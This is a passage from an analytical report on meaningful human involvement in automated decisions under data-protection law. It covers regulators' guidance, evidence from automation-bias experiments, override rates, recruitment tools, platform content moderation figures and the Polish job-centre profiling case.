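The AP's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the guidance as practical help, so Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) goes too far in describing it as requiring all this. But ignoring the guidance can have legal consequences. In August the AP summed up the test for the tax authority in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) ("Explanation of the request to draw up a plan"), citing the final version of the guidance. Under this test, human involvement is meaningful if a person's assessment, not the computer's, determines the consequences. If time pressure or an unclear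 system hinders the employee, the decision may still count as solely automated.

The final version also covers AI literacy, according to Digital Policy Alert. The AP's summary of the responses, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), records that several respondents had asked for this. Respondents also asked what counts as a decision and when a decision significantly affects somebody, but the AP left both questions for later guidance.

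The AEPD proposes assessing a reviewer's involvement in four respects. The first is "competence", by which it means the power to change the outcome. The others are preparation and training, independence and diligence, and means, which include information, resources and time. The AEPD speaks of the degree of involvement but gives no scale or pass mark. Adding up points would make little sense, because even great expertise and plenty of time make no difference if the reviewer cannot change the outcome.

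In its September 2025 report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the EDPS lists twelve common assumptions that it considers wrong or unsafe.

| Subject | Assumptions the EDPS rejects |
|---|---|
| The technology | It will operate only in the conditions its designers expected. It will hand unusual cases to a person. |
| People working with the technology | Automation does not influence their judgment. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. Reviewers have the authority to decide. They have workable tools for overriding the system. People and machines together do better. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight makes up for a system's defects. |
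| The reviewers | They know what to do. They are able to do it. They intend to protect the people affected. |

In its report, the EDPS calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions. This test is stricter than the one in WP251, and the EDPS says it is not interpreting the law. A loan officer who studies every file and has full authority but decides badly would pass the WP251 test and fail the EDPS one. Experiments on accuracy therefore cannot settle whether a particular decision was solely automated, but they are better evidence on whether human involvement protects anybody.

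### The argument that people cannot do it

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known case against relying on reviewers. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because agencies can point to a human safeguard that does not work. Both the AP and the EDPS cite his review.

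The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the first of these arguments in 1983, long before the GDPR. Organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, she wrote, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. The EDPS recalls that she called this an "impossible task". A loan officer, for example, cannot recalculate a score built from hundreds of factors and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

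A 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists supports Green's position. They assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. According to the EDPS, this affected radiologists at every level of experience. This is fairly strong evidence because the participants were experts doing a task from their own profession.

Other studies are less discouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and often no knowledge of them. Studies of experts doing work that resembled their jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no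 incentive to check the AI's output. Its subgroups of the nine studies add up to ten, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact counts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Green's claim is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can review software effectively, but it is a sound warning that an organisation should not assume its staff can.

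### Information the software does not have

The AP explains why a reviewer may need more than the software's own data. A misplaced comma can turn an ordinary amount into an apparent fraud. An address field may be empty because the person has a protected address, and a warehouse employee who clocked in late may have been at the dentist. The software flags a problem in each case, but a reviewer who can look further soon finds the innocent explanation. The AP says that if reviewers cannot consider such explanations, the decision may still be solely automated.

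The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in recruitment. A tool ranks candidates by their answers to interview questions. The recruiter reads the answers as well as the scores, also has the candidates' CVs, and then decides whom to reject.

The AP warns that too much data may overwhelm a reviewer, and that asking for further details can burden the person concerned. The law also limits the use of sensitive data, so a reviewer is not allowed to collect everything that might be useful.

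The largest relevant experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), supports this criterion only indirectly. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. They used the results to train models to predict who would perform well. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had done.

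The professionals saw an applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The models used some or all of the same characteristics, so the professionals had nothing of substance to add. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI than by making their own choices. They followed it so rarely that they earned no more than colleagues who had no AI. The researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants, so the advantage of following the AI might have been smaller with new applicants.

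One would expect this if reviewers disagree with a fairly accurate model without having any information it lacks. In interviews afterwards, participants said their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities. They may be right, but they had no opportunity to show it in the experiment.

### Authority to overrule

In its August summary, the AP wrote that an employee must be able to go against the algorithm and must do so when necessary. Formal permission is often not enough. The AP's draft describes Polish employment offices that used an algorithm to profile jobseekers. The staff handbook said the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned employees not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Employees rarely made corrections. The AEPD mentions less obvious pressures, such as a limit on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, or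 a large investment in the system that makes people reluctant to question it.

A reviewer's caution can be rational. If a loan officer confirms a wrong refusal, part of the blame falls on the software, and the applicant may never find out. If the officer lends despite a low score and the borrower defaults, everybody can see who made the decision. The AP therefore wants organisations to assess the quality of reviews without punishing people for mistakes. The EDPS checklist of May 2026 adds that operators should be able to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault.

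The most useful experimental evidence on this point comes from a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions that they were told came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Under the EDPS report, reviewers might have to explain a rejection, whereas under the AP's draft they should be able to justify either choice. The AP's approach is better for documenting reviews. The obvious design lets a reviewer accept an output with one click but requires written reasons for rejecting it, which makes accepting easier. Requiring reasons in both cases does not favour acceptance, though it takes longer and reviewers may start to paste in standard sentences.

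Loyalty to the employer may restrain reviewers even when nobody threatens them. The EDPS reports that employees in the Joint Research Centre's study put the company's interests before fairness. This finding comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, not from the experiment with 1,411 people. It is believable, but it is weak evidence of how common the attitude is.

### Competence, training and explanations

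The AP expects reviewers to have a broad understanding of the algorithm and enough knowledge to make the decision themselves. In fields such as medicine, one person may not have both kinds of knowledge, so the AP suggests a team. Training should cover which inputs matter most, how often the software is wrong and which groups it flags more often. The ICO's *Task 5*, part of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, says training should address excessive distrust of automation as well as excessive trust.

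A general warning does not seem to be enough. Gaudeul and colleagues used two kinds of model. The "generic" AI took account of gender and nationality, and the researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The "fair" AI ignored both characteristics, and participants knew this. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged answers from an AI system they knew to be usually, but not always, right. It concludes that giving such people useful help is far from simple.

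Practice with real mistakes looks more promising. The EDPS cites research in which people who encountered system failures during training later showed less automation bias. It recommends that training include examples of wrong outputs and instructions on how to respond to them. This is a modest and cheap measure, though reviewers may still miss kinds of error they haven't practised on.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories, some of which came with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce over-reliance if the task was difficult, the explanation was simple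 and participants had an incentive such as money. The EDPS cites both studies and a third, from 2021, in which explanations increased over-reliance.

These results are compatible if an explanation's value depends on whether it helps the reviewer check the answer. "Poor payment history" makes Ana's low score sound reasonable and gives a loan officer nothing to investigate. "Phone bill unpaid since March, registered at this address" is also short, but the officer can compare that date with the day Ana moved in. None of the experiments tested exactly this distinction, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

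Human involvement can be meaningful even if nobody can explain the model in terms people understand, because a reviewer can still assess the case independently and reach a different conclusion. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation took the stricter view that it cannot. The AP notes that reviewers without insight into the algorithm would essentially have to evaluate the whole case again. To have meaningful involvement, an organisation with an opaque model would therefore need nearly as much human work as it would without the model.

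### Time and workload

The AEPD shows that a workload can make meaningful review impossible, however qualified or well trained the reviewer is. Someone who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each in a working day would have to read about 21 pages a minute.

Neither the AEPD nor the AP sets a minimum time for a review, which is sensible because checking a date takes less time than judging whether a family can live on its income. In its draft, the AP asks how long reviewers normally take, how many cases they handle and whether they must complete a minimum number each day. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and rest periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

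A maximum number of files per shift is a better control than a minimum, but it only makes proper review possible. A limit of 60 files in an eight-hour shift allows eight minutes for each, yet a reviewer could still confirm all 60 in the first half of the shift. The organisation needs other evidence to know whether proper review took place.

Research on time pressure is suggestive but not very specific. According to a 2017 aviation paper cited by the EDPS, people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and urgency can make this worse. But a pilot who has seconds to respond is in a rather different position from a benefits officer with a full inbox.

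Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering supposed benefit overpayments, is closer to an office setting. According to the EDPS, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because management wanted volume. This account covers one failed programme, so it cannot separate the effect of too little time from that of poor instructions. It does show that the purpose of a target matters as well as its size, since employees who know that managers count only completed cases have little reason to use spare time for review.

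### When the reviewer sees the machine's answer

People often judge later information against the first piece they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. The AP warns that a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence a reviewer in this way, and that a risk score displayed in red may suggest guilt. It also cites a 2021 study by Green and Yiling Chen in which people were more likely to see a risk when they were shown an algorithm's risk score.

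In an earlier experiment, from 2019, Green and Chen gave participants case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without a risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that participants anchored on the score, and that it widened the racial disparity in their decisions in some conditions. A reviewer meant to correct a system's bias may therefore pass it on.

The natural remedy is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the output. The AP calls this "cognitive forcing" and proposes using it on several decisions to test whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgment. The EDPS says showing the output later can reduce automation bias, and gives the example of radiologists who interpret an image before they see the AI's assessment. But it lists the timing of outputs among the things an auditor should examine, which suggests it does not consider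 one order best for every task.

Delayed disclosure also has drawbacks. The reviewer has to do the whole assessment, so the organisation saves much less time than it hoped. People may also become attached to their first opinion and reject a correct output that contradicts it. A lender might accept the lost time for refusals but not for every application. To address the attachment to first opinions, it could ask a colleague to examine cases where the officer's assessment differs from the model's output.

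Delay achieves less when software has already selected the cases. A Dutch tax official who receives only flagged returns knows that the software found something in each of them, even if the screen hides the reason. The AP suggests mixing in some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that the official cannot treat a file's arrival as evidence against the taxpayer. Some people then have to answer questions only because the organisation wants to keep its staff alert, so this works best when the check is light.

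Small changes to the display may also help. The AP proposes control questions and more variation in how the software presents its results, for example by naming a specific risk such as burglary instead of giving one general score. It warns that different presentations could lead to different decisions, so the organisation must make sure it still treats people equally.

### Monitoring the reviewers

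The AP describes the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. The rate measures how often reviewers disagree with the software, but not whether they disagree in the right cases. In an invented example, software produces 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each change 40. The first studies the files and changes only wrong decisions, while the second chooses which to change at random.

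| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 40 | 2 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 0 | 38 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 10 | 86 |

Without any review, 50 decisions would have been wrong. The random reviewer considerably increases that number but looks exactly as independent as the careful one. An organisation that rewards a certain override rate would encourage random overrides.

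The regulators therefore also recommend tests with known answers. The AP's draft and the ICO's *Human review* suggest "mystery shopping", in which the organisation plants misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. The EDPS wants organisations to record how quickly and accurately reviewers respond to such planted errors, and to measure how many errors they detect as well as how often they override the software. It also recommends testing how reviewers decide without the software.

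Airport security already works this way. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they missed one. The EDPS reports that this keeps screeners attentive, but gives no figures. The method suits luggage screening better than decisions about people, because a planted threat has a clear answer, while two competent officers may reasonably disagree about whether to grant a loan. Organisations can still plant factual errors, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, as long as they remove the test cases before sending any decision letters.

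Another way to check reviewers is to have two of them assess the same case separately, as the AI Act requires for remote biometric identification. The EDPS points out that this reduces the influence of the first opinion. How often the two disagree is also some evidence of whether they think independently. But both may see the same score and make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

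Monitoring intended to detect uncritical acceptance of a system's outputs can also encourage it. The Polish staff avoided corrections partly because the system recorded them, yet the EDPS and the ICO both want organisations to log overrides. The AP acknowledges that monitoring can have a chilling effect and says the outcome depends on how the organisation carries it out and explains it. A sensible precaution is to examine accepted outputs as closely as rejected ones. The EDPS's checklist allows for this by recommending samples of decision logs, for example 10% of the total, that include different kinds of outcome.

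### Reviewers who add their own bias

People may show automation bias, but they may also reject correct outputs, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Respondents to the AP's consultation described a combination of the two, "selective automation bias", in which a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group of people but trusts their own judgment for another.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment was well suited to this because it compared professionals who worked alone with those who had the fair or the generic AI. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The table shows the average effect of gender and nationality on the participants' choices.

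| Participants' support | Number | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | No remaining bias against men | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

With the generic AI, the average preference for women turned into discrimination against them, even though participants followed its recommendations only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. So reviewers can disagree with a discriminatory system very often and still make discriminatory decisions under its influence. A regulator who saw only the override rate would have judged these reviewers to be highly independent.

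Gaudeul and colleagues found that the fair AI did not solve the problem either, because participants overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. However, these preferences affected their choices no more strongly with an AI than without one, so the results did not support the researchers' concern that prejudiced reviewers might use even a fair system to discriminate more precisely.

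In the Commission's own account, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment clearly supports the first claim. The second is harder to assess, because it requires a comparison with an AI that decides alone. Since the generic models strongly favoured men and participants followed them only weakly, participants probably reduced the discrimination, though they did not remove it.

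The experiment's design also makes its results weaker evidence against well-organised review. The researchers paid participants for choosing applicants who performed well and did not instruct them to correct discrimination. In the interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An employer that provided both might get better results, though the experiment did not test this.

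Reviewers may not notice their own bias, because each choice can have a respectable reason. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend testing the AI and also monitoring the decisions for bias after human review.

### Whether better design answers Green

Better screens, training and workloads would remove many of the causes of failure described so far, but they do less about a difficulty in the guidance itself. The EDPS advises organisations not to use systems that need frequent correction. Reviewers in organisations that follow this advice will see few errors, and the EDPS also observes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. If one output in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 40 a day will see an error about once a week. Planting errors for reviewers to find makes mistakes more frequent, and is probably the regulators' most direct answer to Bainbridge's argument.

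Green's argument that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable is harder to answer with training. At a conference in September 2024, he and the researcher Ben Wagner warned that organisations can blame reviewers for harm caused by the choice or design of an algorithm. The AP took up the warning and says that responsibility must not rest with the reviewer alone. The EDPS asks organisations to look for the underlying cause of a failure before blaming an individual. Both responses are reasonable, but they depend on the organisation being willing to investigate its own decision to use the software.

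Green proposed that before a public body uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that choice and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have a say in the approval. The regulators have moved some way towards this. The AP's draft advises organisations to test an algorithm together with its reviewers before deployment, including how much time the reviewers need and what knowledge they lack. The EDPS discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight.

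Neither regulator requires such a test before treating a decision as human. A controller may even have a reason to avoid one. If a bank planted 20 obvious errors and its loan officers missed 18, the bank would have created strong evidence that their involvement was token, and an authority could ask to see that evidence.

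## How organisations staff human review

Few organisations have to publish who reviews their software's decisions, how many cases each reviewer handles or how often reviewers change the result. The ICO's 2026 findings on recruitment are the best recent evidence about private employers, although the ICO studied procedures rather than outcomes. Large online platforms must report staffing and reversals under a separate EU law. The most precise override rate comes from Polish job centres, where staff changed the software's result in 0.58% of cases.

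### Employers who believed that a manager decided

*Recruitment rewired*, by the ICO, draws on conversations with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* gives the number as 37. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit or investigate them. Employers who agree to discuss their hiring with a regulator probably think they have little to hide, so practice at other employers may be worse.

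According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers mostly used automated tools to fill jobs that attract many applicants, and to assess graduates and other beginners whose CVs reveal little. The tools scored CVs, written answers, psychometric tests and games. Some evaluated the language and tone of video interviews to predict an applicant's personality. Employers tended to use the tools early in recruitment, before an applicant had dealt with anyone in person.

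Most employers regarded this as support for a human decision. They told the ICO that hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually chose who went through to the next stage. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of people near the bottom. In its case study, a tool labels each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green applicants, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

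The ICO considers the rejections of red applicants solely automated, even though the same manager makes human decisions about the green applicants in the same round of hiring. The rejected candidates, who have the most reason to want a review, are the least likely to get one. An employer cannot establish whether a whole recruitment process is solely automated by describing the manager's role, because the ICO wants meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate.

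Organisations limit human review largely for economic reasons. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each (an assumed figure), reading them all would take 833 hours, or about 22 working weeks. If a tool marked 1,000 applicants green and the recruiter read only those, it would take 83 hours. Nearly all the saving comes from not reading the applications that the tool scored low.

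A manager who rejects an applicant after glancing at the software's red label is reacting to the software's conclusion, and would probably have rejected the applicant whatever the CV contained. An employer might reply that recruiters have always skimmed weak applications, and that nobody called those rejections automated. This has some force, because a ten-second look at a CV is a poor review with or without software, but a recruiter who skims a CV at least reacts to something the applicant wrote.

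The ICO states its main finding with varying confidence. In one place it writes that most employers thought they were using decision support, but the evidence indicated otherwise. In its summary it writes that many employers are "likely" to be relying on solely automated decisions, and elsewhere that some "may" have misjudged their tools. None of these statements is a count, so they do not show what percentage of employers misjudged their tools.

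Because these employers did not realise they were making automated decisions, they had not properly informed applicants about them or set up the safeguards that the law requires. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision and asking a person to review it, which the ICO considers a good basis for those safeguards. But applicants have less reason to use these procedures if they wrongly believe that a manager has already read their application.

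Many employers begin with "kill questions", which applicants can answer only with yes or no, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. The ICO says an automatic rejection based on these answers is not a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anybody. That is reasonable for the right to work, where the employer has no choice, but less convincing for a qualification that the employer chose to require. An applicant who has an equivalent foreign diploma and answers "no" may need human review as much as one with a low score. The ICO's position is also hard to reconcile with the Working Party's example of the automatic speeding fine, which follows a fixed rule too.

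The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-check company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. This figure deserves little weight because Zinc sells services to recruiters and the survey asked respondents to describe their own practice, which the ICO found employers misdescribing. Someone whose colleague clicks through a list of candidates marked red would probably have answered that a human rejects them.

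### The Dutch hiring report and the missing figures

The *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* ("AI & Algorithms Report Netherlands"), which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published in February 2026, also has recruitment as a special theme. The AP finds that employers and applicants both use AI much more than before. Employers use it for everything from writing job advertisements to video interviews by virtual recruiters, while applicants use it to polish their letters and CVs.

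The AP is particularly concerned about online tests. Some employers use games as a first filter, and outsiders cannot tell how some of these tests accurately predict who will suit a job. In one example, the employer sees more detailed results than the applicant, which leaves the applicant little chance of disputing them. Recruiters may also have difficulty, because if they do not know why a game score should predict performance, they can depart from it only by relying on other evidence. An application letter is weaker evidence than it used to be if AI has polished it.

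The AP says the public has only a limited overview of which hiring systems are on the market and which organisations use them. It considers progress on registering algorithms insufficient, because registration is rarely compulsory. It expects the AI Act to help. The Act's database will list high-risk hiring products, but private employers will not have to register that they use one.

Basic figures on human review in private firms are missing. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires banks, insurers or employers to publish the number of their reviewers, their caseload or their override rate. Article 26(2) of the AI Act will require competent staff and the Platform Work Directive requires enough staff, but neither sets a maximum caseload. Even in court, Uber did not document the qualifications of its team in Kraków. A controller should describe its human involvement in its data protection impact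 assessment, but it need not publish the assessment, and the ICO found that some employers had not completed a full one.

Responses to the AP's 2025 consultation show some of the practical obstacles people encounter, but not how common these are. Respondents included public bodies, companies, trade associations and academics, and the AP summarised their responses without naming them.

One obstacle is that organisations often buy their software from outside developers. Respondents asked whether a customer can demand changes or has to accept design choices that limit its reviewers. If the screen has no place for an applicant's explanation, for example, reviewers may never see it. Respondents also pointed out that people focus on the information in front of them and forget what is missing, so a tidy screen may make an incomplete file look complete.

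Another respondent advised organisations to write down what reviewers should do when they doubt a result. Without such a procedure, an unsure reviewer has to either accept the output or overrule it on their own, and accepting is usually easier. Others wanted organisations to train managers as well as reviewers, which is sensible because managers generally set the workload.

Some respondents went further and argued that software should not present the reviewer with a finished decision and that a human should step in earlier. This would work well in the ICO's case, because a manager who never saw a red label would have to read the application to form a view. But the employer would lose much of the time saving it bought the tool for.

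### Moderators on Facebook and TikTok

Online platforms publish firmer numbers because the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires it. A platform may let software remove a post, but if the user complains, Article 20(6) requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint and forbids the platform from making it solely by automated means. As under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the human becomes involved after the automated decision. The word "supervise" leaves unclear whether somebody has to read every complaint.

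According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms must report the error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must publish their reports at least every six months and include their moderators' qualifications and language skills. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026, so comparisons with earlier ones need some caution.

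Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of user content in the EU from January to June 2025, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Software made 81% of these removals, though the share varied greatly by type of content.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
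| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% |

The automated share is 81% overall but 66% without spam. Facebook seems to use people mainly where the meaning of a post depends on context, as with a threat that might be a joke between friends. This is a sensible use of limited staff time, though the overall figure doesn't show it.

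The boundary between human and automated removal is also less clear than it appears in the table. Some of Meta's technology looks for copies of material that the company has already identified as breaking its rules. If a moderator judged a photograph and software then removes a thousand copies, a human has considered the photograph but not the users who posted it, one of whom may have been a journalist reporting on it.

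Meta says it manually reviews every notice of allegedly illegal content from Facebook users and applies the original decision to duplicates. It received about 654,000 such notices in the six months and removed or restricted content in response to roughly 19% of them. The median time from notice to action was 9.2 hours. This includes waiting time as well as review time, so the review itself may have taken ten seconds or an hour.

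TikTok relies on software even more. It removed around 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today's report on the company's filing. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU, 64 more than in its previous report but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

These figures are not enough to calculate a moderator's caseload. The 5.9% of removals that involved a human come to about 6.1 million, or 1,640 per moderator, which is 13 a day over 125 working days. Moderators also review posts they decide to leave up and handle complaints, so someone who removed 13 posts in a day may have examined 30 or 600.

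Meta appears to be cutting staff too. Drecksler (2026), in an e-commerce newsletter, reports that its moderation workforce for the EU fell to roughly 5,900 from about 7,700 in March, in line with a plan to shift work to AI. The figures are second-hand and cover more than Facebook. Having fewer moderators may not mean less time for each case, because the software also reduces the number of cases they review. Checking this would take data on how many cases still reach a person, and the DSA does not require platforms to publish how many each moderator handles or how long a case takes.

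### What the reversal figures can show

The DSA's figures on complaints come closer to an override rate. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, which reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

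The figures are strong evidence that review after a complaint can change outcomes on a large scale. People mostly complain when they think the platform has made a mistake, so the 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions. The 52% comes from an even smaller group of users who were determined enough to take their dispute to an outside body.

Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". An invented example shows how this can be compatible with a reversal rate of 30%. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 24 of them wrongly, so that 97.6% of its decisions are correct. Forty users complain, 12 of them with a good case, and the platform reverses those 12 decisions, or 30% of the 40. The other 12 wrongly removed posts stay down because nobody complained about them.

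Even a small error rate affects many people at this volume. If 2.4% of TikTok's automated removals in the first half of 2026 were wrong, that would be about 2.3 million uploads. The true number could be higher if the company counted every unchallenged removal as correct, because it would miss errors that users did not notice or did not bother to contest.

A reversal also does not prove that a moderator studied the complaint. A platform that discovers a faulty rule may restore thousands of posts at once without reviewing each one. The reversal rate shows that complaints have an effect, but the quality of individual reviews has to be checked separately.

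### Polish job centres, 2014 to 2019

An override rate is available from Polish job centres, where reviewers saw the software's result while dealing with the person. From 2014, the centres used the software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. About a third were assigned to the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes. People could not appeal against their profile.

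Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the program in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. It used 24 questions and filled in eight of the answers from existing records. A counsellor asked the unemployed person the other 16 and ticked a prepared answer to each. The program then calculated a profile, which the counsellor could change.

According to ministry data, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had made a change at least once. About half the staff therefore knew about the function and were willing to use it, so ignorance of it cannot be the main explanation for the low rate.

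Counsellors knew that the ministry could check their changes, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add that each change required a written justification, which took time.

Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. In one understaffed office, an interview took about seven minutes and staff processed 60 to 70 people a day, enough to fill a whole working day. Nationally, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted no more than four minutes, or at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions.

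The ministry's instructions may also have mattered. In its training materials, the ministry told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. Counsellors could easily have seen the override as a way to catch dishonest applicants, more than as a way to correct the program when it misjudged an honest one.

The 0.58% figure understates how much counsellors influenced the results. They decided how to explain a question and which answer came closest to what the person had said. The program offered 22 reasons why somebody might have difficulty finding work, but homelessness was not among them, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills instead. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human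 Says “No” to a Computer*, call such practices invisible because staff worked around the program without openly correcting it.

This influence would be hard to classify under the GDPR. Unlike an employee who merely signs, the counsellors affected the outcome. But they did so through the data they entered, and the person being assessed could not see which answers the counsellors had ticked. A counsellor who adjusted the answers to get somebody a training place used the same hidden power as one who denied a homeless person a place, and neither had to justify the result.

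In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job centre staff said the program was useless in their everyday work, so automation bias is at best a partial explanation for why staff accepted its profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected the circumstances in which they work. She identifies factors related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish case supports her argument, because the ministry might question staff's corrections, and a laboratory experiment would not normally include that pressure.

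In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that the law behind the profiling violated the constitution, and a year later the government decided to stop using the program. The digital rights group Panoptykon had campaigned against the profiling and persuaded the country's human rights commissioner to bring the case.

### Time for each case

A regulator can estimate the time available for each case from the number of cases and staff hours. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 cases in a 7.5-hour day. That leaves an average of 2 minutes 15 seconds per case, less than half the length of the average Polish interview. If breaks, meetings and slow software take up an hour and a half of the day, the average falls to 1 minute 48 seconds.

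A loan officer would need more than two minutes to read Ana's application and payslips and discover that the unpaid phone bill is not hers.

The average does not prove that every review is token, because reviewers can divide their time unevenly. Someone who spends one minute on each of 150 routine cases has six minutes for each of the other 50. But the reviewer first has to recognise which cases are difficult. A reviewer who relies on the software's score for this is in the same position as the hiring manager who reads only the green applicants, and errors the software made with high confidence will get the least attention.

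The calculation is more conclusive when it starts from the time a company says its staff spend on each case. If they spend ten minutes, one reviewer can handle at most 45 cases a day, and 200 cases a day need at least five reviewers. A company with that caseload and only one reviewer cannot be spending ten minutes on each case.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers change ten decisions, an override rate of 1%. Eight of those changes correct errors, and two make correct decisions wrong. The reviewers are therefore right in 80% of their overrides but catch only 16% of the errors. The other 42 errors remain, so with the two new ones, 44 people receive a wrong decision.

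With a more accurate system, the same reviewers' figures would mean something else.

| | 50 errors in 1,000 | 10 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs changed | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors corrected | 8 | 8 |
| Share of errors caught | 16% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 44 | 4 |

A low override rate may therefore come from inattentive reviewers or from software that is rarely wrong, and we can't tell which without knowing how many errors the software made. The Polish figure has the same limitation. If the program misjudged 5% of people, counsellors corrected at most about 12% of its mistakes, even if every change they made was right. If it misjudged 1%, they may have corrected up to 58%. The interview times and the pressure against corrections are better evidence of superficial review in Poland than the 0.58%.

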